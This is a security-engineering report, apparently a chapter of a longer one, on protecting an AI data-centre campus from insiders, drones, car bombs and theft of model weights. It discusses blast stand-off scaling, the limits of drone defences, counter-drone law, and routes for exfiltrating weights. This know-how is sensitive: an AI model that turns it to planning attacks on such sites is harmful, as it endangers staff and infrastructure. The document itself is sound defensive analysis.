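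Vetting reduces the chance of hiring an attacker. Under the draft, everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the two highest of the draft's five levels, investigators would also interview the applicant and referees. The employer would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Vetting is of limited use because spies are rare. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a spy, and the screening flags 80% of spies and 5% of honest people. Among 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 50 honest people. The owner could reject everyone flagged and lose good technicians, or investigate each one, but either way would miss the fifth of spies whom the screening did not flag. Vetting is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring people in the data halls.

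Construction brings many more strangers onto the site. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a security plan before the owner awards the contract. Its site controls include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. During a renovation, barriers must keep builders from entering or seeing working areas. At a campus that opens in stages, this means treating the unfinished hall almost as a separate site, with its own gate and no shared corridors. NPSA also advises owners to keep sensitive design details out of public planning documents.

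The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection, tests for counterfeits and confirmation of where components came from, to catch tampering before delivery. It also calls for owners to test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

Sampling can find a fault that affects many chips, but it will probably miss a single altered chip. The campus might have about 200,000 chips. If the owner tests 1% of them and an attacker has altered 2,000, the sample will almost certainly include some of the altered chips. If the attacker has altered only one, as the campus's DBT allows for, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it. To protect against that attack, the owner would have to inspect every delivery for signs that it has been opened, or make it hard for a supplier's staff to tell which customer will get which part.

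### The cost in working time

These measures take time every day, and people who find them too slow may start propping doors open. The table gives rough figures for the example campus, where technicians enter the halls 300 times a day and do 200 hours of work there, half of it alone. Contractors do another 40 hours a day in groups of four. All the figures are invented, and a real owner should time its own staff.

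| Measure | Assumption | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Guards who can respond in 240 s | Six on duty at all times | 144 |
| Stronger hall doors | 15 seconds each way | 2.5 |
| Vestibules, searches and handing in phones | Two minutes each way | 20 |
| Two-person rule | A second person for work now done alone | 100 |
| Escorts for contractors | Two for each group | 20 |
| Repeat vetting | 200 people every 13 months, ten hours each | 5 |
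| Inspection of deliveries | 50 parts a day, 15 minutes each | 12.5 |
| Shielded racks, if installed | Opened and resealed 60 times, ten minutes each | 10 |
| Checks on builders, during construction | 1,000 people, five minutes each | 83 |

The total is about 400 hours a day. At $100 an hour, that would cost $40,000, or 0.6% of the campus's $7 million daily running cost. The table doesn't include delays. A new technician may have to wait months for clearance, and engineers who want to run another pipe through the enclosure may need approval first.

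Slow repairs could cost more than the wages. One idle rack costs the owner about $100 an hour, so a three-hour wait for an escort costs only about $300. But if a fault has stopped a training run across both halls, every hour of waiting costs about $290,000. An owner that adopts the two-person rule should therefore have at least two cleared technicians on every shift, including nights and holidays, and keep tested spare parts inside the secure area.

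## Hardening against drones and blast

The example campus's guards can interrupt nearly every intruder who walks towards the racks, but a drone can fly over the fence, and either drones or a car bomb could stop the computing from outside the building. The campus's design-basis threat (DBT) includes up to three small drones, each carrying up to 5 kg, and a car bomb equivalent to 225 kg of TNT.

Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the US military's work against drones, wrote a short guide to protecting sites from them, *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure*. SlashGear's *Camo, Nets & More* dates it to 30 January 2026. The task force recommends putting obstacles in a drone's way, hiding important assets and looking for pilots well beyond the fence, and it thinks many of these steps are cheap. The guide has no prices or test results, so it is more useful as a list of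 options than as evidence that they work.

### Why outdoor equipment is hard to armour

Nearly all of the 300 MW that the campus's computers draw turns into heat. If fans removed this heat without evaporating water, and the air warmed by 10°C on the way through, they would have to move about 25,000 cubic metres of air every second. At 2.5 metres per second, that requires 10,000 square metres of openings, more than the area of a football pitch. A solid roof close above the fans would restrict their airflow or push hot air back into the intakes. Evaporating water reduces the airflow required, but the plant still needs large openings.

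Substations pose a different problem because air is part of their insulation. Bare conductors need a wide gap between them and any earthed metal, so a protective net that sags in a storm could cause an outage. Armour around a transformer must let heat escape, account for the risk of an oil fire, and leave room for a crane to lift out a failed unit. Removable armour allows crane access, but taking it off slows the repair.

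Designers can still put walls around the sides, gratings over the openings and nets high above the conductors, but these protect less well than a concrete box would.

### Stand-off distance, walls and roofs

The usual defence against a car bomb is stand-off distance, the space between a possible explosion and whatever it could damage. The distance at which an explosion produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive, a rule blast engineers use to compare bombs of different sizes.

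Suppose the campus's walls can withstand the 225 kg bomb at 60 m. A bomb eight times as large would produce the same peak pressure at 120 m, but the pressure would last about twice as long and push the wall further, so the safe distance is probably somewhat more than 120 m. If cars could get as close as 30 m, a 28 kg bomb would produce the same peak pressure at the wall.

Greater distance from a blast requires more land. If the buildings and outdoor plant fill a square 400 m wide, a 60 m strip on every side enlarges the site from 16 to 27 hectares, and a 120 m strip enlarges it to 41. An owner on open farmland may not mind, but one in a city may have no land to buy. Some US reactor owners made the same complaint in 2003. The strip needs barriers that stop a moving car, and guards have to inspect delivery lorries before they cross it.

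None of these measures keeps a drone away. By the same rule, 5 kg of explosive at 17 m produces the same peak pressure as the car bomb at 60 m, and a drone can get much closer than 17 m. The damage would cover a smaller area, but a wall that passes the test for the car bomb could still fail where a drone hits it.

Reinforced concrete resists blast better than brick because the steel inside lets it bend and holds the pieces together. Roofs are harder to protect because builders normally size them for weather and light equipment. A concrete slab 30 cm thick weighs about 720 kg per square metre, several times a typical allowance for snow. Over a hall of 20,000 square metres, it would add more than 14,000 tonnes to the load on the columns and foundations.

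An architect can plan for that weight in a new hall, but adding it to a finished one could mean rebuilding most of the structure. The task force recommends shielding selected critical systems instead of enclosing a whole site. On the campus, these might be the control room, the indoor switchgear, the network rooms and a shelter for staff. A heavy roof over those rooms would help against the small drones in the DBT but is unlikely to stop a cruise missile.

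### Nets, screens and decoys

A net catches a drone, tangles its propellers or sets off its explosive some distance from the equipment. The task force suggests nets or tensioned cables over power equipment and entrances, and expects even modest obstacles to deter cheap consumer drones. A heavier or faster drone may break through, and one that explodes in the net can still throw fragments and burning debris onto whatever is below.

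Nets are much less likely to protect a cooling plant from several drones than from one. Suppose a campus's nets stop each drone 60% of the time, independently, and one drone is enough to shut down the cooling. If three drones attack, the nets will stop all of them only 22% of the time, and less often if the first one tears a hole.

Russia has probably tried these measures on more industrial sites than any country at peace. According to Antoniuk, it has used nets, metal barriers and smoke screens, and in August 2026 workers reportedly began putting up metal frames for nets around electrical equipment in Moscow. The Russian oil company Rosneft, which had every reason to want such defences to work, conceded in a leaked document that they could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris. An owner might still pay for a net that stops half the drones.

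Screens and tents hide the target. A photograph in the task force's guide shows temporary tenting over a data centre's backup generators. The task force favours concealment because it needs no special legal powers and can't escalate a confrontation. It should work best against a pilot who steers by camera and hasn't studied the site. A drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need a view of the target, and satellite images from before the tent went up will still show what is under it. Smoke has the same limitation, and the campus's fans would draw it in.

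The guide also suggests decoys, structures that look important but aren't. A dummy generator is easy to build. A dummy cooling plant would look real on an ordinary camera but probably not on an infrared one, because the real plant releases 300 MW of heat.

### Detection and interception

The task force estimates that pilots usually control commercial drones from 1 to 3 miles away, and it wants security staff to patrol that area and learn to recognise the pilots. A circle with a 3-mile radius covers 28 square miles, far more than six guards can search, so the owner needs help from the police and neighbours. A drone that flies itself may have no pilot nearby.

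Radar, cameras, infrared sensors and microphones can detect the drone itself. If they detect one 2 km away flying towards the campus at 20 metres per second, staff have 100 seconds before it arrives, which is too little time for the guards or the police to respond. To give the police the 720 seconds they need, the sensors would have to detect the drone and identify it as a threat more than 14 km away. An alarm still helps because people can move away from the outdoor plant, and operators may be able to save a checkpoint.

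Defenders have to intercept the drone within those 100 seconds. A jammer drowns out the radio link to the pilot or the satellite signals the drone navigates by, and some systems send false commands to take control of it. These methods do little against a drone that needs neither signal. They can also disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). In November 2026 five US departments agreed on a common process for testing and deploying counter-drone systems. Under it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews proposed systems for safety.

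Guns, lasers and interceptor drones don't depend on the target's radio, but they create falling debris. Facilities Dive quotes a 2023 RAND report that raised "significant questions about the practicality, safety, and effectiveness" of shooting drones down. Interceptors have improved since then, but falling debris is still a hazard.

Prices for civilian sites are hard to find. ExecutiveGov's *DroneSec Lands DOW JIATF-401 UxS Threat Intel Contract* reports that in September the US Army awarded ten contracts, worth up to $4.15 billion in total, to protect high-priority domestic defence sites. One order under that programme, for the Air Force, was worth $80.5 million. The article doesn't say how many sites the order covers, so the price per site is unknown. Even if it covered only one, the order would equal about 0.7% of the example campus's capital cost. For a private owner, the law is usually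 a larger obstacle than the price.

### Building underground

Soil and rock above a hall absorb blast and keep drones off the roof. The computers would still need 300 MW of electricity from the surface and would have to send the same amount of heat back up, so the substation and cooling plant would mostly stay where drones can reach them. Excavation also adds cost, time and a risk of flooding, and it doesn't help a campus that already exists. An underground room makes more sense for small items that are hard to replace, such as spare drives holding checkpoints, which the owner could bury cheaply because they need little power or cooling.

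### What a US owner may do

US law treats a drone as an aircraft. Bringing one down may break the Aircraft Sabotage Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* explains. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, according to Security Magazine. Jamming is a separate offence under Section 333 of the Communications Act, which bans deliberate interference with licensed radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed in *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026) that the ban covers private companies.

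As of December 2026, a private owner may build walls, hang nets and watch for drones, but may not jam, seize or shoot one down. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, radar, cameras, infrared sensors and microphones need no special counter-drone authority, though a radar may need an FCC licence. Sensors that intercept signals between a drone and its pilot are legally riskier. 2M Technology's *Counter-Drone Laws for Private Facilities* (2026), a vendor's guide, treats passive radio monitoring as legal, but the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) warns that intercepting communications may raise problems under the wiretap laws. An owner should get legal advice before buying such a sensor.

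The main recent change is the SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. It lets trained state and local officers, but not site owners, disrupt or destroy drones that pose a credible threat, including threats to critical infrastructure. Under an interim rule of July 2026, the officer who triggers the countermeasure must have completed a two-week course and personally hold the certificate. Officers must also weigh the threat against the harm from falling debris and notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on the system. Contractors can't get a certificate, so the campus's own guards could not take action against drones even if the police hired them.

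The Congressional Research Service notes that a critical infrastructure site can have a standing plan for up to 365 days. That would allow officers to stay at the campus with their equipment. They would need to be there already, because police called from outside could arrive ten minutes after a drone. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people. By 1 July the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, enough for about 12 such posts nationwide. The number has presumably grown since, but these officers are also in demand at stadiums, prisons and airports.

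The legal basis for police jamming is also uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes a temporary FCC permission, issued on 2 July, for police to use approved systems. It lasts 180 days, until about 29 December, unless the FCC extends it. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade body, asked the FCC in August to reconsider, arguing that Congress never exempted local police from Section 333. CTIA is protecting its members' networks, but the Act contains no explicit exemption, and the FCC had to infer one.

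Owners of critical infrastructure may eventually get more counter-drone powers. According to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, the Act requires a report to Congress on whether the police can protect critical infrastructure and, if not, how to extend counter-drone powers to its owners. The report is due on 18 December 2026, one year after the Act became law. Any new powers would need another law.

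In May 2026 the FAA proposed letting private owners apply directly for a ban on drone flights over their sites. Under the rules then in force, they needed a government sponsor, as Venable (2026) explains. Autonomy Global's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Fixed-Site Restrictions for Drones* lists large data centres among the eligible sites. An applicant would have to show that an attack could have a "debilitating impact" on a region or the country, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions*. This might be harder to show for a site that trains one company's models than for one that hosts systems for banks and hospitals.

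A drone flight restriction would last five years, and the FAA (2026) expects the owner to call the police when a drone breaks it. DroneXL's *FAA Section 2209 NPRM Drops* (2026) stresses that the restriction would not give the owner power to stop the drone. It would mostly keep hobbyists away, but that would still help staff take the remaining drones more seriously.

### How other countries differ

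European Union members have no common approach. The table shows the position in October 2026, based on Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones*.

| Country | Who may bring down a drone at a critical site |
|---|---|
| France | Approved operators and their contractors, near designated sites, under a law of August 2026 |
| Poland | Designated security units working for operators, inside restricted zones |
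| Austria | The state; the government announced plans in September to give operators similar powers |
| Germany | The police; the interior ministry is reviewing how operators could take part |
| Finland | The authorities and armed forces; the head of the national grid company wants to keep it that way |

In France, operators must seek permission before acting against a drone, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). Even with permission, they might hesitate until they know who pays if a falling drone injures someone, sources at two energy transmission companies told Reuters. France wants to automate most of the process so that an ordinary security worker can launch a response by pressing a button. That would save seconds but would not settle who is liable for a mistake.

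UK law is closer to that of the United States. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate interference with radio an offence, and the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 gives enforcement powers mainly to the police. Gulf governments have relied on military air defence and limits on civilian flying. The United Arab Emirates banned private drone flights in January 2022 after an attack on Abu Dhabi. A ban makes any drone suspicious, but it can't stop a hostile state from launching one, and such an attack affected Amazon's customers there in 2026.

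### Russia's decree

In late August 2026, Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it adequately, including against drones. Antoniuk, citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the rules also affect data centres, particularly those that serve government agencies, banks and large service providers.

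Some operators had already started to strengthen the defences around their outdoor equipment. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, expected capital spending to rise significantly and customers to eventually pay for it. Moving away is difficult because much of Russia's capacity is around Moscow and St Petersburg, though some companies were considering moving data east of the Urals as early as 2023.

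The threat of losing control of a site gives its owner a strong reason to spend money, which may be what a government at war needs. But it may also lead owners to buy whatever satisfies an inspector, as a fixed design basis threat can. Rosneft's document implies that a company could install everything on the list and still lose the site, so a fair rule would have to judge owners by what they installed, not by whether an attack succeeded.

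### Whether armour is worth the money

A drone can cost a tiny fraction of what it destroys. DroneXL called the attacker's cost in the March strikes on Amazon "trivial". A defence can still be worthwhile if it costs the owner less than the losses it prevents, even when the attacker spends far less.

Suppose nets, walls and gratings around all the campus's outdoor plant cost $40 million and last ten years, or $4 million a year before upkeep and interest, and would prevent 70% of the outages that drone attacks would otherwise cause. If each outage lasts six months and costs $1.3 billion, the defences would save the owner about $910 million per attack on average. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.44% ($4 million divided by $910 million), or one attack in about 230 years.

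This calculation depends heavily on the length of the outage, not on the price of the drone. Large transformers can take years to replace, according to Reuters. If the halls stood idle for two years, the loss would be $5.1 billion, and the defences would be worth buying even if an attack were expected only once in about 900 years.

The 70% success rate is the least well supported number. If three drones attack and any one of them can cause the outage, the defences would have to stop each drone about 89% of the time to achieve it. Nobody has published results that would support that for a data centre. If the success rate were 20%, the owner would need to expect an attack every 65 years to justify the defences.

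Cheap drones matter indirectly. More people can afford to attack, and they can try again, so the yearly chance of an attack goes up. Cheap drones can also exhaust a defender's supplies. Firing a $50,000 interceptor at a $1,000 drone is sensible if the drone would otherwise destroy a transformer, but an owner with 20 interceptors has none left for the twenty-first drone. A concrete wall doesn't run out, though repeated hits can break it.

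Armour is also harder to justify for owners whose assets are spread out. The German energy company E.ON runs about 2,720 substations, and spending even $1 million on each would total $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Leonhard Birnbaum, argues that operators must assume some attacks will succeed. The example campus has $11.4 billion of equipment and buildings in one place, so its owner can justify much more armour per site.

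The armour would have to cover both the substation and the cooling plant, because an attacker can choose whichever is less protected.

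## Removing the site features an attack depends on

Two halls on the example campus depend on its only substation. The owner could ask why they do, instead of armouring the substation. This leads to a different way of designing a site, in which engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, then look for the site properties that make each loss possible, and consider particular attackers only near the end.

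### Starting from the loss

The best-documented method of this kind is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers developed to prevent accidents. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case in which a security measure stopped a service even though every part worked as intended. A car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

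STPA begins with agreement on the losses. The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A hazard has to be something the designers can influence. Reactor engineers can't control the wind, for example, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. For the campus, the result might be:

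| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider has a usable copy of the weights | Readable weights are somewhere the owner doesn't control | Weights must be unreadable outside the controlled area |
| The developer relies on an altered chip or model | Unchecked hardware or models are in use | Only checked hardware and models may run |
| The computing stops for more than 30 days | Neither hall has both power and cooling | At least one hall must keep both, or get them back within 30 days |
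| Someone dies or is injured | People are close to a fire, blast or falling debris | People must be able to reach shelter in time |

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components or solutions at this stage, because engineers may then overlook better ones. The third constraint doesn't mention armour, so the engineers could meet it with a wall, a second substation or a store of spare parts.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. On the campus, managers instruct technicians, technicians set the control software, and the software runs the pumps. Temperature readings travel the other way. Each controller, human or software, acts on a model of the system that may be wrong. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same pump.

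The analysts then examine how each command could cause harm. One command, for example, sends a checkpoint to an off-site store. The software could send it to the wrong place, send it before encryption has finished, or leave the link open afterwards, and each of these could lead to theft. It could also fail to send the checkpoint, which would leave the only copy on a site that someone might destroy.

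Finally, the analysts look for causes. The link might stay open because the receipt never arrived, or because an intruder blocked it. STPA-Sec, a security version of the method, adds deliberate causes such as blocking the receipt, and looks for vulnerabilities instead of hazards. The designers can then see which features the causes share. All three routes to theft in this example need an outgoing link that can carry a whole checkpoint, so removing that link would close all of them.

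A thief can copy a file without altering any of the commands that run the site, so an analysis of commands alone may miss some thefts. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) therefore proposes tracing data as well, and applies the original and extended methods to a digital car key. Analysts protecting model weights would probably need to trace both commands and data.

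Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus others, and cost much less. Leveson created the method, though, and a longer list of scenarios doesn't prove that a site will suffer fewer losses. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is or determine how thick a wall needs to be, so an owner who removes the features he can will still need a design-basis threat (DBT) for the barriers that remain.

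### Pruning an AI data centre

In March 2026 Comer and Young described applying STPA to an AI data centre that had to withstand attack by a state. They listed the steps in the data centre's work, cut every step and feature it could do without, and then defined how the remaining controllers had to behave. They repeated this in more and more detail. Thinking of the data centre as a factory, with inputs, a process and a product, helped them discuss what it needed before choosing any equipment.

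The design rules out networking, keeps staff to a minimum and accepts interruptions. It also uses fixed software, custom single-purpose equipment and strict limits on which physical items can enter. Each choice removes something an attacker could use. For example, a thief can't use a maintenance connection if none was installed, and a supplier's spy has fewer chances to get an altered part into a building that accepts few parts.

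Comer and Young say that, because of early agreement with executives, work that might have taken two months took two days, though they don't compare this with a team using another method. An owner can't simply give the handbook to the architects, because Comer and Young also found that the detailed stages needed subject specialists and that a team departing far from standard STPA needed an experienced facilitator.

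RAND, where Comer works, makes similar choices in its August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre, which runs finished models rather than training them. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts and joins them with data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre, a light sensor at the other, and nothing that can send a signal back. The design includes only the features the site needs. For the most critical components, it uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification.

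A diode on an incoming link lets questions and data in but nothing out, so an intruder can send malicious code through it but can't receive a reply or stolen data over the link. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, argue formally that a receive-only connection removes whole classes of threat from an isolated AI terminal. The argument holds for the attackers they define, but they have filed a patent application on the design, so independent review would be welcome. Their terminal's user sits in front of it, whereas a data centre that serves people elsewhere has to send answers out, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers.

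RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers who train models change their code constantly, so fixed software would burden them much more than an agency that runs one finished model for months. Even that agency could not fix a newly discovered software flaw until someone brought in an approved replacement. Comer and Young also tolerate interruptions, which would be easier for an intelligence analyst to accept than for an ambulance dispatcher.

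RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so nobody can yet report how such a site performs. The design also focuses on secrecy and keeping the model unaltered. A drone that wrecked the cooling plant would still shut the site down, as it would any other data centre.

Adding protection to an existing site is usually quicker than removing features from it. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND lists 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders, and expects developers to be able to introduce them within six to 12 months. An owner with a working campus will probably start by adding protection, and remove features when a new hall or a major refit makes it practical.

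### Evidence from crime, chemicals and reactors

Nobody has measured how well feature removal protects AI data centres, but other fields have practised it for decades.

In the 1970s Ronald Clarke and other researchers at Britain's Home Office began to study how to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to change the offenders. They called this situational crime prevention. In one of its best-known cases, West Germany unintentionally reduced motorcycle theft in 1980 by giving police the power to fine riders on the spot for not wearing a helmet. People who stole motorcycles on impulse rarely had a helmet with them, so they became easy to notice. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only a few thousand.

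The police didn't need to know who the thieves were, which is the main attraction of the approach for a designer who knows little about likely attackers. But most of the deterred thieves were presumably opportunists. A professional could bring a helmet, and an intelligence agency with a year to prepare is much more like a professional than an opportunist.

Chemical engineers developed a similar idea after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that plants should hold smaller amounts of dangerous material instead of adding more equipment to control it. Engineers now call this approach inherent safety, and it also includes substituting safer substances, running processes under milder conditions and simplifying the plant. The gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984 was an intermediate product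 that the factory had stored by the tonne, and other manufacturers later cut their stocks of it.

Removing a hazard also prevents attackers from exploiting it. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, the Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, DC, replaced the chlorine gas it kept in railway tank cars with a form of bleach, so an attack on the works could no longer release a chlorine cloud over the city. In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, surveyed 284 facilities that had made changes of this kind. About half of those that gave a cost had spent less than $100,000. The survey covered only facilities that had gone ahead, so it leaves out those that found the change too expensive. Switching to bleach also moved some of the risk to bleach factories, which use chlorine themselves.

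Nuclear engineers have applied the principle to both theft and sabotage. Since 1978 a US-led programme has helped research reactors switch from highly enriched uranium, which a thief could use in a bomb, to fuel that is of little use for one. More than 100 reactors and related plants have since converted or closed. Sites that depend most on a feature tend to be the last to give it up. Several of the most powerful research reactors still use highly enriched uranium after decades of work on a replacement, because they need a denser fuel to maintain their performance.

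Some newer power reactors can cool themselves without pumps or outside electricity, so a saboteur would achieve much less by wrecking the backup generators. In August 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed relaxing some security requirements for advanced reactors whose designers could show that the radiation reaching the public after an attack would stay below a set dose. The evidence for these designs comes from calculations, because none has been attacked. If owners then employ fewer guards, the plants will be cheaper but not necessarily safer.

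Chemical plants are a better guide to preventing theft than to preventing sabotage. A data centre can hold fewer copies of the model weights, just as a chemical plant can hold less chlorine. But removing computing capacity to protect it from sabotage would defeat the purpose of the site. Against sabotage, the owner can mostly change only how the equipment is arranged and how quickly it can be replaced.

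### Features of the example campus

The table applies this to the campus. The prices are rough, and the construction prices are invented.

| Feature | Attack it enables | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One substation | Cutting power to both halls at once | Two half-size substations on opposite sides of the site, with separate grid lines | $60 million extra |
| Outdoor cooling plant in one yard | Stopping both halls by damaging one place | Four separate blocks, any three of which can carry the load | A third more plant, about $100 million |
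| Scarce spares | Causing a long outage with brief damage | Spare transformers and pumps in a distant store | $25 million |
| The whole training job at one site | Halting the job with one successful attack | One hall built at another site | 5% slower training, about $128 million a year, plus a second guard force |
| Wide outgoing network links | Copying the weights in minutes | A physical limit of 1 megabit per second, with larger transfers on encrypted drives | Slow transfers; little joint training with other sites |
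| Weights readable on stolen hardware | Taking a drive or server | Encryption in storage and in use, with keys only for approved chips | At least 2% of computing, about $51 million a year |
| Staff in the halls every day | Insider theft and tampering | One repair visit a week | About 2% of racks idle, about $60 million a year |
| Land near a border or public road | Short-range drones and shelling, or a car bomb | Other land, or a rerouted road | Modest before purchase; perhaps impossible afterwards |

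Each of the two substations would feed one hall, so an attack on one would leave the other hall working and cut the loss from $7 million a day to $3.5 million. Keeping both halls running after such an attack would require two full-size substations, at roughly twice the price of one. The Security Industry Association, a US trade body, recommends several independent utility feeds in its *Data Center Security Principles*. The owner should check that the feeds are independent beyond the site, since two lines that meet at the same grid station 10 km away would both fail if that station did. Separation also helps less against an attacker who can hit several places at once, as Amazon's customers learned in the Gulf.

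Dividing the cooling plant works well with armour because the campus no longer has to stop every drone to keep running at full power. In the earlier example, nets that stopped each drone 60% of the time gave the campus a 22% chance of surviving an attack by three. With four blocks, the campus could lose one and still run at full power. If each drone that gets through destroys a different block, the chance of keeping full power rises to 65%. The chance that all three get through is about 6%, and the remaining block could still cool a third of the load. This only works if the blocks are far enough apart that a fire in one won't spread to another, and if they don't share a pump room or control system.

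Spares look like the best value in the table. If a spare transformer cut a two-year outage to 60 days, the loss from idle halls would fall from $5.1 billion to $420 million, whether the cause was a bomb, a drone or a factory fault. The spare has to be the right model, in working order and stored far enough away to survive the attack. The owner also needs a crane and a crew who can install it. Keeping enough spare computers is harder. Holding 1% of the hardware in reserve would cost $78 million and cover ordinary failures, but not the loss of a hall.

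Changing the location costs least before the owner has bought or leased land. The Security Industry Association wants security specialists involved before then, to check present and future neighbours, among other things. But developers look for power first, so the specialists may have to choose between two sites that are both near a public road. Moving away from a border puts a site out of range of artillery and small drones, but long-range drones and missiles can cross most countries. A remote site is also further from the police, so it has to rely even more on its own guards.

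### Limiting what can leave

A campus with a 100-gigabit link could send out a 2-terabyte set of weights in under three minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take 185 days of continuous sending, long enough for someone to notice. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on bandwidth in their draft standard because it would still work if every other defence against theft over the network had failed. A thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model could shrink the file severalfold, so the owner should set the limit well below what the full file size suggests.

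How low the limit on outgoing data can be set depends on what the site does. A campus used only for training sends out little apart from logs and an occasional checkpoint. A campus that generated a million words a second for customers would need about 48 megabits per second, and a thief who took over the whole link could remove the weights in about four days. If monitoring restricted the thief to 1% of the traffic, it would take more than a year. A busy inference site therefore can't rely on the limit alone.

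The limit does almost nothing for research secrets, since ten megabytes of code would get through a 1-megabit link in 80 seconds.

A thief may also carry the hardware out, so it is important that the weights on it are unreadable. Drives are fairly easy to encrypt, but chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so they need confidential computing. The hardware then hides data in use from the rest of the machine and gets the keys only after proving that it is in an approved state. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for AI security, and the development of a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth.

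NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that its chips reach up to 98% of their normal inference speed with confidential computing switched on. The table lists the loss of speed as at least 2% because NVIDIA's figure is a vendor's best case, for up to eight linked chips. A training run across thousands of chips could lose more.

Locking AI weights to approved hardware is weakest against someone with physical access to that hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that releases the keys only to machines that meet the developer's conditions. The system can't distinguish a genuine machine from an attacker using a signing key extracted from a chip, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips. Thiergart and colleagues add that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical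 attacks from the threats they design against. They advise developers to approach chip makers early, because new hardware protections take years to develop. Until those protections are available, the owner still needs guards who can stop people from removing a server from the building.

### Many sites or few copies

An owner worried about sabotage would naturally spread the work out, but RAND (2024) advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Some weights are still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

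Spreading computing across more sites makes losing all of it at once less likely, but gives thieves more places to steal the model weights. If each site has a 2% yearly chance of having its weights stolen, moving from one site to three raises the chance of a theft somewhere to almost 6%. How much the move reduces the chance of losing all the computing at once depends on whether one attacker could reach all three sites.

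Spreading training across distant sites also slows it, because chips take longer to exchange results over hundreds of kilometres of fibre. The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data would slow the exchange far more, so Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could swap results once a day on encrypted drives. A van that delivers 2 terabytes in four hours carries data about 1,100 times as fast as a 1-megabit-per-second link. But the van would give attackers a new target, and each site would work for a day without the others' results. Nobody has shown that a leading model would train well that way.

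Ordinary links between sites also need protection. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But the Security Industry Association advises using fewer suppliers and products, because they are simpler to maintain and have fewer weaknesses. An owner could reasonably follow the association's advice for door locks and cameras, and pay for two suppliers where a single flaw would expose the weights.

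The conflict is easiest to resolve for backups, because they only have to survive. Operators can store encrypted checkpoints in several distant places and keep the keys elsewhere, but they then have to protect the keys from both theft and loss.

Cryptographers can divide a key into five parts so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. Suppose each part has a 2% yearly chance of being stolen and a 2% chance of being destroyed, and that these events are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least three parts in a year is then about 1 in 13,000, and the chance that the owner loses at least three is the same. Dispersing the parts makes both theft and destruction of the key less likely, whereas dispersing running computers doesn't do both. The people who hold the parts should be in different places and answer to different managers, or one corrupt manager could collect enough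 parts to recover the key.

A contract for a smaller reserve site would give the developer somewhere to run the backups and keep the most important work going. The site would have to meet the same security level as the campus before the developer sent the keys there, and the week after an attack would be too late to get it ready.

### Fewer people and slower repairs

Anyone with access to the halls could help an attacker. If one in 1,000 people is a spy, a staff of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one, compared with about 4% for a staff of 40. Fewer entries are also easier to supervise, because guards can search each person more carefully when four people enter a week than when there are 300 entries a day.

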